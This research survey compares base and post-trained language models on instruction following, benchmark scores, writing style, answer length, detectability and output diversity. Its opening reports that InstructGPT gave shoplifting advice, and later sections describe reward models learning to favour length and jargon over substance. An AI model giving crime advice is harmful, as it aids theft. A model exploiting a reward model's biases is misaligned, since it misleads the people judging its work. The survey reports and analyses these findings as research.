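In one example, the prompt asked for ways to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 responded with more questions, including how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave advice on shoplifting. In this case, the base model's failure to answer was less harmful.

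### Where post-training made scores worse

Post-training lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's zero-shot scores on several public tests. The table gives the results by training stage. "PPO" is RLHF alone, and InstructGPT is RLHF with continued pretraining mixed in.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
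| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing an ending (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Most of the loss on DROP had already appeared in the SFT model, while the large losses on SQuADv2 and translation appeared with PPO. Mixing in pretraining text reversed much of the losses, except on DROP. In experiments with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, strengthening the KL penalty instead, even to a hundred times its usual strength, did not undo the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP.

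The design of the tests explains how these results fit with the contractors' strong preference for InstructGPT. Each prompt ends at an obvious place for an answer, such as the word "Answer" and a colon, and OpenAI cut every sampled output off at the first line break. If a base model would have gone on to write more questions, its score does not suffer. When the layout of the prompt already shows what should come next, post-training has less to fix, and its side effects on the answers are easier to see. But InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on RTE, which asks whether a conclusion follows from a passage. It was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-3.

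### What five examples do for a base model

Zhang and colleagues tested how much worked examples could reduce a base model's zero-shot weakness. They had ten models, at temperature 0.3, summarise 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from XSum, a collection of BBC stories. The prompt gave the article and asked for a three-sentence summary, or one sentence for the BBC stories. Three paid annotators marked each summary as faithful to the article or not, and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

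All ten models received five examples in one condition. Six OpenAI models, three base and three instruction-tuned, also ran zero-shot. The sizes of the tuned models are guesses based on their product names, and their exact training is uncertain too, so the study cannot separate SFT from RLHF. These are some of the average ratings for CNN/DailyMail:

| Model | Examples | Faithful (share) | Coherence | Relevance |
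|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 0 | 0.29 | 1.92 | 1.84 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0 | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| Smallest instruction-tuned model | 0 | 0.88 | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| Largest instruction-tuned model | 0 | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 5 | 0.86 | 3.73 | 3.85 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 5 | 0.99 | 3.95 | 4.34 |

Zhang and colleagues found that, without examples, the smallest instruction-tuned model beat the largest base model at summarising on every measure. They concluded that instruction tuning, not size, was the key to zero-shot summarising. They noted that the largest GPT-3 often ignored the instruction and wrote something irrelevant.

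Adding five examples to the prompt removed most of the difference. The largest GPT-3's coherence rose from 2.65 to 3.95, closing nearly seven-eighths of the gap with the largest tuned model. Its relevance rose about three-quarters of the way, and its summaries became just as faithful. The largest tuned model gained nothing from the examples, and its coherence stayed at about 4.1. The examples did not change GPT-3's weights, so it must already have been able to write decent summaries, even though it did not do so when given only the instruction. The zero-shot gap is therefore a good measure of the difference for someone who simply asks for a summary, but a poor measure of how much tuning adds to a model's ability to summarise.

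The remaining gap may be due as much to the examples as to the models, because a model can copy the examples' faults along with their format. Zhang and colleagues took their examples from the datasets' own reference summaries. Annotators rated the CNN/DailyMail references at only 3.20 for coherence, lower than the summaries GPT-3 wrote when given five of them. They judged only 37 per cent of the references for the BBC stories faithful to the article. With five of the BBC references as examples, the largest GPT-3's coherence rose from 2.78 to 4.69, but the share of its summaries that were faithful fell from 80 to 69 per cent. The largest tuned model's share fell from 97 to 77 per cent.

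In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) asked text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned GPT-3, to summarise recent CNN articles in three sentences and BBC articles in one, without giving it examples. It kept to the requested number 98 per cent of the time. Earlier that year, OpenAI had listed summaries of a set number of sentences among the tasks InstructGPT had difficulty with. The study included no base model, so it does not show how much of text-davinci-002's reliability came from tuning.

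### Recent base models without examples

Some recent base models respond to bare instructions far better than GPT-3 did, so the zero-shot gap has probably shrunk, though by amounts that vary widely between models. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) tested six open base models on 500 maths questions with no template. GPT-4o-mini then classified each output as an attempt to answer or a continuation of the text, regardless of whether the answer was right. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models attempted an answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which is much larger, did so least often.

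Liu and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data explains the difference. Qwen2.5-Math was pretrained partly on question-and-answer pairs of the kind used for chat models. If it learned from them as continuous text, it had already been through something like SFT. The term "base model" would then describe the stage at which its developer released it more accurately than the kind of text it had learned from.

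The IFEval test uses instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. In *G-Zero* (2026), the untuned Qwen3-8B-Base scored between 43 and 62 per cent, depending on how strictly the program counted. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model of similar size from another company, scored between 58 and 75 per cent, though it is not a tuned version of the Qwen model. The Qwen base model still followed about half of the instructions, which is much better than GPT-3 did in the serendipity example.

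Base models do not reliably follow zero-shot instructions, so *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives its base models three worked examples. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) put survey questions to Qwen, Mistral and Llama models and asked for the number of an answer option. The base models gave a much larger share of invalid answers than the tuned versions, even though their prompt ended with the start of a reply and left only the number to fill in. Larger size did not prevent invalid answers, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama had the most both before and after tuning. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests knowledge of population statistics, tuning raised several models' scores from zero on some tasks but occasionally made DeepSeek and Gemma 3 models worse.

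One recent result seems to favour base models, but the base and tuned models were sampled differently. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of open models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With no examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 91 per cent and the tuned version 58 per cent. A problem counted as solved if any one of 20 attempts was right, and the sampling method for the base models deliberately tried a range of first tokens. With eight examples in the prompt, the tuned Llama solved 91.5 per cent, so it clearly could do the maths.

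The choice of grader may also have contributed to the result. On a harder maths test, the base version of Qwen3 14B led the tuned one by 10.8 points under one automatic grader and by 0.8 under another. The study is good evidence that base models can solve these problems, but much weaker evidence about whether a user who asks once will get a usable answer, because a model can get full marks even if it fails to answer 19 times out of 20.

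### Recent models on writing tasks

In 2022, OpenAI had people rate the outputs of a base model and its post-trained versions when the prompt contained only an instruction. None of these studies repeats that comparison with current models. Researchers who compare base and post-trained models on longer writing tasks generally give the base model examples first, so it fails to follow the instruction much less often.

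*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) compares base and tuned versions of the Olmo models, whose post-training consists of SFT, DPO and RLVR. Its 7,000 how-to tasks were collected from the web and range from selling a share in a flat to glazing nuts in a slow cooker. Each prompt gave the goal, the materials and the exact number of steps to write. Both versions of a model saw the same three examples, but the tuned version's prompt ended more like an instruction. A judge model then checked for any failure serious enough to prevent the goal from being achieved, such as a recipe that leaves out the cooking times. Its verdicts matched the majority of human annotators about 80 per cent of the time.

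| Model | Success, base (%) | Success, post-trained (%) | Wrong number of steps, base (%) | Wrong number of steps, post-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 1B | 6.4 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 37.0 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 22.3 | 27.4 | 5.7 | 0.1 |
| Olmo 2 32B | 35.5 | 40.6 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.9 | 30.2 | 2.0 | 0.03 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 38.3 | 43.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

With examples to copy, base models of 7 billion parameters or more nearly always wrote the right number of steps. Post-training raised their success rate by about five points. That figure may slightly overstate the gain, because the judge tended to favour longer answers and the post-trained models wrote a little more. For Olmo 3 7B, the relation that Chang and colleagues measured between length and success would account for about one of the five points. The 1-billion-parameter model did not improve, and after post-training it got the number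 of steps wrong more than three times as often.

For the two larger Olmo 2 models, these gains are much smaller than those from the last stage of pretraining, when the developers switch to more carefully selected data. That stage raised Olmo 2 7B from 10.4 to 22.3 per cent and Olmo 2 32B from 17.7 to 35.5, but it added only about three points for Olmo 3 7B, less than post-training did.

*ListQA* (2026) finds a similar division on questions that call for a list of facts. The base models received examples and the tuned models did not, because a zero-shot test of the base models could not have distinguished missing knowledge from a failure to grasp the format. Tuning clearly improved the content of the lists for all three pairs of models but improved their format only marginally. The base models' typical formatting fault was mixing plain items and sub-bullets inconsistently.

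### What the later stages add now

SFT and then RLHF each greatly improved how well InstructGPT followed instructions. Recent work suggests that reinforcement learning can also teach instruction-following without SFT first, at least where a program can check the result. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) applied RLVR directly to base models and, for comparison, to models that had already been post-trained. On IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B reached 87.8 per cent when trained from the base model and 89.1 when trained from the tuned model. Llama 3.1 8B reached 88.2 from the base model and 92.2 from a Tülu 3 checkpoint that had been through SFT and DPO. The researchers did not score the base models before training, because those models had no chat template.

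A model that scores high on IFEval may not follow other instructions equally well. Before extra training, the Tülu 3 checkpoint scored 81.1 per cent on IFEval but only 25.2 per cent on IFBench, which uses less familiar constraints.

The gains can also be confined to one language. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes Evon, a model built for Indian languages, and compares its final SFT checkpoint with a checkpoint after 40 steps of reinforcement learning. The share of IFEval prompts on which the model followed every instruction rose from 66.4 to 82.8 per cent in English but fell from 52.7 to 50.6 per cent on a Hindi version of the test. *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that both checkpoints ran with the same test software and sampling settings, so different test conditions do not explain why only the English score improved.

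## Differences in wording, grammar, length and formatting

A base model and its post-trained version write differently even when both do what a prompt asks. Researchers usually study this by having a model continue the opening of a human text, because a base model can do that without worked examples. They can then compare the output with what the author wrote next. But this means much of the evidence on grammar and vocabulary comes from something few chatbot users ask for.

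### Grammar and vocabulary

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) used 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction and podcasts. The researchers gave each model about 500 words of a text, asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the author's next 500 words. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B. They call the post-trained versions "instruction-tuned", but Llama 3's post-training includes DPO as well as SFT.

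One study compared human and model writing on 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as the human authors, as in a sentence where a wrestler "leaning on his agility" dances around the ring, "evading" heavy blows. It used nominalisations (nouns built from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often, and the agentless passive ("the window was broken") about half as often. The post-trained Llama models also overused participial clauses and nominalisations. The Llama base models were closer to the human rates on all three features. Larger models mostly had the same habits as smaller ones.

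The differences in vocabulary were larger. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human authors did and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23 per cent of its texts. The words that the Llama base models overused most look accidental by comparison. The smaller model's most overused word was "Deborah", largely because one output repeated the name 308 times.

The Llama pairs are good evidence about post-training because each pair shares a base model, but the two versions may not have received the same prompt. The paper describes one request for all six models but does not give the wording sent to each. The post-trained Llamas sometimes began with "Here is the continuation of the text", which suggests that at least these models received an explicit instruction.

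Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) report in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* that they prompted base and post-trained models differently. Base models received only the first 500 words of a text from a collection of British English. Post-trained models tended to summarise such a text or answer questions in it, so they also received an instruction to continue in the same manner and style for at least five thousand words.

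The benchmark combines Biber's features into six dimensions, such as how informational or personally involved a text is, and measures how far a model's continuations are from the human ones. Llama 3.1 405B Base did best in English. Its distance from the human continuations was comparable to the distance between the first and second parts of the human texts. The post-trained version failed completely on some texts, and those outputs had nearly the same scores. The result applies only to English, because neither version produced usable Czech.

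The extra instruction could account for some of this gap, because a prompt alone can change style considerably. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo ChatGPT's long default system prompt instead of a short instruction, the model's style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own earlier output.

The benchmark also includes davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, which reproduced human style well. It has no post-trained counterpart in the benchmark, so differences between it and GPT-4.5 could come from the model generation as well as from post-training.

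*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compares base models from 2023 with newer post-trained models, using opening paragraphs from the *New York Times*, so even more factors differ at once. The older models' sentences averaged 18 to 19 tokens, the journalists' about 22, and the newer models' 26 to 30. Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer made up more than a third of the older models' output and about a third of the journalists', but at most 4 per cent of the newer models'. The newer models also used a narrower range of grammatical constructions.

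These figures can't isolate the effect of post-training, because the two generations of models also differ in size and pretraining data and wrote about different news. Their prompts differed too. The older models continued from a headline and three words, while the newer ones were told that they were professional journalists and had to write one paragraph of several sentences. The closest match is between two Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. The newer one averaged 25.9 tokens per sentence and the older one 18.4, but they differ in version and prompt.

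### Why preference training can lengthen answers

RLHF often makes answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal et al. (2023) investigated why by applying PPO to SFT versions of Llama-7B, an early Meta model, using three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human annotators' choices between answers to general questions. Stack uses votes on answers from technical question-and-answer sites. RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences, so training on it is not strictly RLHF.

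| Preference data | Longer answer preferred (%) | Average tokens, SFT | Average tokens, PPO | Reward gain not due to length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7 | 100 | 230 | 2 |
| Stack | 59.6 | 203 | 257 | 53 |
| RLCD | 63.1 | 59 | 94 | 27 |

The researchers calculated the last column by sorting answers into 20-token length bands and comparing the rewards of SFT and PPO answers within each band. On WebGPT, PPO answers scored hardly any better than SFT answers of similar length, so nearly all of the gain in reward came from longer answers.

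The WebGPT annotators chose the longer answer 55.7 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.23. A weak KL penalty can amplify such a slight preference, as it could for InstructGPT. With the penalty weight of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, this gap would multiply the odds of the longer answer by about 300 at the optimum. Training may not get that far, and a reward model does not learn one fixed bonus for length, but the calculation shows how a small imbalance in the data could more than double the length of answers.

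The reward models also relied on length more than the annotators' choices alone would suggest. On WebGPT, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.72. Balancing the training data by length removed the correlation but lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing, so the model had evidently learned mostly to favour long answers. Balancing worked much better on Stack. The resulting language model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and won 57 per cent of comparisons with answers from ordinary PPO.

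In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, the model trained this way won 56 per cent of its comparisons with the SFT model, against 58 per cent for ordinary PPO. The judges were simulated annotators built from OpenAI models, which may favour long answers. But such a bias can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48 per cent, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained model's. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding by repetition and pushed the model towards more descriptive answers.

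Other kinds of reinforcement learning can lengthen answers too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports the same growth when the reward comes from a checklist. Things an answer should include made up 90.2 per cent of the checklist's weight, and longer answers included more of them.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school maths answers rewritten to be wordier but still correct. An older reward model scored the wordier versions higher, while some leading recent ones penalised them. The lengthening that Singhal and colleagues measured in 2023 may therefore be weaker, or even reversed, in a language model trained with a recent reward model.

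### Lists, headings and set phrases

Preference data may also encourage lists. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5 per cent of the time. The researchers also rewrote answers to chatbot users' questions as lists and showed both versions to reward models and people. Both groups strongly favoured the lists, and they disagreed in only about 15 per cent of cases. They disagreed more than half the time about jargon and vague claims, which the reward models favoured much more than people did. Models' habit of writing lists may therefore reflect what people prefer, at least when they compare two answers side by side. The researchers did not train language models with these reward models, so the size of the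 effect on finished models remains unknown.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 through their training stages, giving the base models three examples in the prompt. Each model developed its own conventions of structure and formatting during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and preference optimisation then strengthened some of them and weakened others.

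Post-trained models differ from one another in their conventions. Among 18 recent models, Qiu and colleagues found the clearest differences in how answers opened and closed, followed by the use of headings. The models' answers were much more alike in meaning and in their mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. If one chatbot always begins with a heading, that habit probably reflects how that product was trained more than it reflects post-training in general.

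### Overused words

"Delve" became notorious as a sign of ChatGPT's writing. Tom Juzek and Zina Ward identified 21 such words in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) and found no evidence that training data, model architecture or algorithm choice explained their overuse, which left human feedback as a plausible cause. In a small experiment, human evaluators' preferences overlapped somewhat with the model's habits, and the results suggested that people may react to "delve" differently from the other words.

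Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.2 3B Base and its post-trained version the same 9,853 prompts. Each prompt was an instruction to continue an academic article, followed by the first half of a medical abstract from 2020. GPT-4o then removed repetition and stray commentary from the outputs. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the post-trained model's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 per million. They report this as an increase of more than 8,000 per cent, but the base figure comes from only one or two uses. A few words on their list of overused words have nothing to do with style, such as "radar", which is there because several of the abstracts were about radar.

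To test whether people like these words, the researchers had the post-trained Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They took the 30 abstracts whose versions differed most and, for each, paired a version that contained many of the words with one of similar length that contained few. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire people to give feedback, and excluded nearly half for failing attention checks or answering too little or too fast. The remaining participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4 per cent of the time. When that version contained "nuanced", they chose it only 46.6 per cent of the time, perhaps because the word stood out.

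A preference of 52.4 per cent is too small for a reader to notice in a single comparison, but a preference of about this size could in theory become a strong tendency under a KL penalty as weak as InstructGPT's. Llama's preference stage used DPO with its own settings, so the size of any such effect in Llama is unknown.

The experiment makes human feedback a credible cause of the overuse, but it doesn't show that preference training introduced it into Llama. The post-trained model had also been through SFT, and its SFT examples may have contained the same vocabulary. Juzek and Ward argue that instruction tuning is not known to cause overuse. Settling the question would require counting how often the words appear in the output of an SFT checkpoint from before DPO.

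### Quality and detectability at each stage

Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, compared three stages of one model: the base Llama-7B, an SFT version and a PPO version. Asked what soil suits a cactus, the base model answered, "Sandy soil is suitable for cactus." The SFT model added a pH range and advice about compost. The PPO model repeated nearly all of that and also covered watering and sunlight, although the question was only about soil.

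The researchers tested two sets of models, one for following instructions and one for answering technical questions. For the instruction-following set, they used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. They then tested how well two detectors of AI-written text could tell the models' answers from human writing. A detector's score is the probability that it rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

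| Measure | Base | SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions: win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | 1.14 | 9.44 | 20.62 |
| Instructions: Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Instructions: GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Technical questions: Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Technical questions: GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Xu and Zubiaga found that each stage of training made answers to instructions both better and easier to detect as machine-generated. On technical questions, the PPO model's answers were harder to detect than the SFT model's. They conclude that RLHF improved quality on both tasks, but on the technical questions the PPO model's answers matched the reference answers less well than the SFT model's on every measure they report.

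The instruction results also have weaknesses. The preferences came from language models imitating human judges, so this was not strictly RLHF. The human texts were experts' answers to biomedical questions, not answers to the same instructions. There were only 100 texts of each kind. Length also matters, because both detectors generally did better on longer texts and the SFT model's outputs were about three times as long as the base model's.

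Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) controlled for length in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human openings, from news articles to short stories, and kept only outputs within 20 per cent of the length of the human continuation. Pangram, the most accurate detector in their tests, flagged 9.2 per cent of the base models' texts and 98.5 per cent of the post-trained models' texts as AI-written. GPTZero flagged 2.9 and 84.5 per cent. Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that did not flag the post-trained texts more often. It also wrongly flagged a good deal of human writing, which is a reason to be cautious about Xu and Zubiaga's results with it.

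A gap this wide is hard to explain without a real change in style, but its exact size depends on the method. Anand and colleagues discarded degenerate base outputs, such as repetitive ones, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to help choose among the rest. They consider this choice conservative, but it could have widened the gap if the discarded texts were easy to recognise as machine-written. A detector trained mainly on chatbot text may also label a base model's output as human because the output doesn't sound like a chatbot, even if it doesn't sound human either.

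The same study also compared the continuations without a detector, by searching a large collection of text from before 2023 for word-for-word matches with each one. In all five genres, human continuations had the longest matches on average, followed by those from base models and then post-trained models.

### Em dashes as a test of attribution

Many readers treat frequent em dashes as a sign of AI writing. Pretraining data contain a lot of Markdown, a simple formatting language in which dashes mark boundaries and list items. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) proposes that models learn from it to connect ideas with dashes, and that RLHF then amplifies or suppresses the habit.

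Freeburg asked twelve post-trained models for 1,000-word essays, nearly always on ten everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09 and GPT-5.4 only 1.43. Two Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1 was within the human range. The task also affects the rate. GPT-4o used 4.12 per 1,000 words in these essays, but Gude and colleagues found very few in its news paragraphs.

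Only one comparison in the paper includes a base model. Llama 3.1 8B Base used four em dashes in 8,186 words (0.49 per 1,000), and its post-trained version used none. If both versions used dashes equally often and each dash were independent, all four would still fall in the base model's text about one time in twenty. The post-trained Llamas used no dashes in the larger test, which makes a real decline more likely, but the base model's rate is still very uncertain. Formatting such as headings and bold text also fell, from 28 instances to 5, so post-training seems to have reduced the use of both dashes and formatting in this family.

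Freeburg had no matching base model to test for OpenAI's models, so GPT-4.1's high em dash rate could come from its pretraining data, SFT examples, preference training or a combination. Freeburg cites a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to users' preferences. This shows that a developer can change the rate deliberately, but not at which stage GPT-4.1 acquired its habit. Freeburg nevertheless concludes that RLHF determines the outcome, which the evidence can't establish. Freeburg acknowledges that a comparison within a model family whose em dash use increases would be a better test, and that the theory is hard to refute because it can explain both high and low rates.

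Some models overuse the "not X, but Y" construction in Mandarin, and the cause is similarly hard to isolate. *Not X, but When* (2026) compares commercial models with twelve open base, SFT and DPO checkpoints of about 7 or 8 billion parameters on the same 1,061 prompts. The commercial models used the construction between 2.38 and 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 times for human writers. Ten of the twelve open checkpoints stayed below 0.5. SFT and DPO therefore don't always lead to overuse, at least as these developers used them. The commercial models may differ from the open ones in size, data and training method, so the comparison can't show which of these is responsible.

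## How varied the answers are when the same prompt is repeated

A single answer from a chatbot doesn't show whether a second run would bring a new idea or nearly the same text. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell give three answers to a request for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. All three call the doctor Dr. Amelia and make her relative elderly or ailing, though the prompt mentioned neither the name nor the illness.

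They attribute this sort of repetition to RLHF and DPO, and say it does not occur in SFT models. Later measurements don't fit that account well. Post-trained models give less varied answers than their base models on most measures, but studies disagree about which training stage is responsible and how much of the lost variety was worth having.

### Measures of variety

The simplest measure counts distinct word sequences. "The frog leapt into the time machine" and "The frog climbed into the time machine" each contain six two-word sequences, and together they contain eight different ones out of twelve. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so researchers usually divide the count by the number they would expect from random draws, which gives a measure called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD). EAD can detect repeated phrasing, but not when two stories have the same plot in different words.

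Embedding distance is meant to detect that case. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The distance between two answers is 0 if their lists point in the same direction and about 1 if the answers are unrelated. Averaging over all pairs (120 for 16 answers) gives one figure for the prompt. This is the best general measure of how similar answers are in content, although it does not show what they have in common.

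The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities, divided by the number of answers. For 16 answers, the score is 1 if all are identical, 16 if all are unrelated, and 2 if there are eight copies of one text and eight of an unrelated one. The score is easier to grasp than an average distance, but it is easy to mistake for a literal count of different answers. Sixteen stories, each at a distance of 0.2 from every other, score about 2.7 even though no two are the same.

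Some studies also measure variety with a classifier that predicts whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. On this measure, usually called natural language inference (NLI) diversity, answers that imply each other score near 0, unrelated answers score 1, and answers that contradict each other score more than 1. It suits questions that can have opposing answers.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

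Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how varied the answers were from 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including summaries, school maths, stories and contested political questions. They used about 500 prompts for most tasks and sampled 16 answers to each prompt from every model, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

The checkpoints are the base model and three lineages trained from it: Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. The Think models, which reason before answering, go through SFT, DPO and then RLVR. Their SFT data are about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly and go through the same three stages, but their 2.2 million SFT examples come from more sources, including three generations of GPT models. The six RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO.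 Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning before taking measurements, so the figures describe only final answers.

The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| RLVR | +4 | −5 |
| *Remaining* | *38* | *34* |

RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of the variety on average. None of the reinforcement learning used a KL penalty, so these results can't settle the theoretical dispute over whether such a penalty protects variety.

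Instruct's 38 per cent loss of variety is the net result of two rounds of SFT, because its SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. The first round cut variety to 38 per cent of the base level, and the second, on broader data, raised it to 62 per cent. This is probably the best evidence in the study that the training data matter, because more training with the same method moved variety in the opposite direction. Karouzos and colleagues caution that some of the recovery may come simply from retraining a narrowed model, whatever the new data contain.

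They also use the data to explain why DPO affected Think and Instruct differently. If a model's answers are already alike, it barely distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one in each pair, so DPO has little difference to amplify. Think's answers were already alike before DPO began, but Instruct's were still varied enough for DPO to reduce that variety.

The researchers acknowledge most of the argument's limits. The two lineages end with almost the same level of variety, so the data seem to affect when variety disappears more than how much is left. RL-Zero's 93 per cent also suggests that going through SFT and DPO at all makes a large difference. A direct test would train two copies of one base model, one on answers from two teachers and the other on answers from many, but the researchers leave that for later work.

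### The averages hide differences between tasks

The results for individual tasks complicate the contrast between Think and Instruct. These are the average embedding distances on six of them:

| Task | Base | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO | Instruct final | Think SFT | Think final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.199 |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.091 |
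| General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.319 | 0.170 | 0.120 | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.146 |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 0.279 | 0.223 | 0.075 | 0.072 | 0.083 | 0.091 |
| BBC summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.282 | 0.083 | 0.081 | 0.090 | 0.092 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.078 | 0.061 | 0.051 |

Instruct's large loss of variety at DPO comes mainly from summaries, harder maths, questions about common misconceptions and predicting the output of code. On open-ended requests, its SFT checkpoint had already lost most of the variety. Across stories, contested questions, general instructions and WildBench (a set of real user requests), the net loss averages 56 per cent of the base level at SFT and only 10 per cent at DPO.

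For stories, the two lineages look similarly varied at every stage, so the breadth of the SFT data seems to matter a great deal for summaries but much less for stories. Karouzos and colleagues say that Think loses more variety than Instruct at SFT on all 15 tasks, but their figures show that the Instruct SFT checkpoint was less varied on two of them, IFEval and WildBench.

How much variety the RL-Zero models kept depended on what their training rewarded. The model trained to satisfy checkable instructions kept 99 per cent of the base model's variety, and the first model trained on code kept 88 per cent. These models also changed less than Instruct and Think in other respects, which makes variety easier to keep. Their accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 50 to 61 per cent, compared with 56 for the base model, 80 for Instruct and 93 for Think.

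### Better stories that resemble each other

The base model's answers varied most on story prompts. Its 16 answers to a story prompt amounted to 6.9 effective answers on the Vendi score, compared with about 2.6 for the final Think and Instruct models. Yet GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's variety but won only about half of its comparisons.

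A reader who wants one story is clearly better off with a post-trained model, if their taste is anything like the judge's. Its less varied answers are a drawback for someone who wants to choose from ten stories, or for a teacher whose whole class has used the same prompt.

The stories are not copies of one another. On the NLI measure, Think scored 1.12 and Instruct 1.02, both just above the level at which texts contradict each other on balance. RL-Zero scored a similar 1.15. The stories' events can therefore differ even when their themes or style are similar, though the classifier behind this score was trained on single sentences and measures whole stories only crudely.

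The measure of distinct word sequences rose instead, from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think. Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that post-trained models use varied wording for similar content. Repetition by the base model could also explain part of the gap. The generation limit was 32,768 tokens, and a base model that doesn't stop on its own may repeat the same phrases at length, which lowers its lexical score.

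### Fewer wrong answers and fewer kinds of right answer

A model that stops making mistakes will give less varied answers, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than to be right. To separate this effect from a real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks whose answers a program can check and measured embedding distance first among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. The removal of errors can't explain a loss of variety among correct answers.

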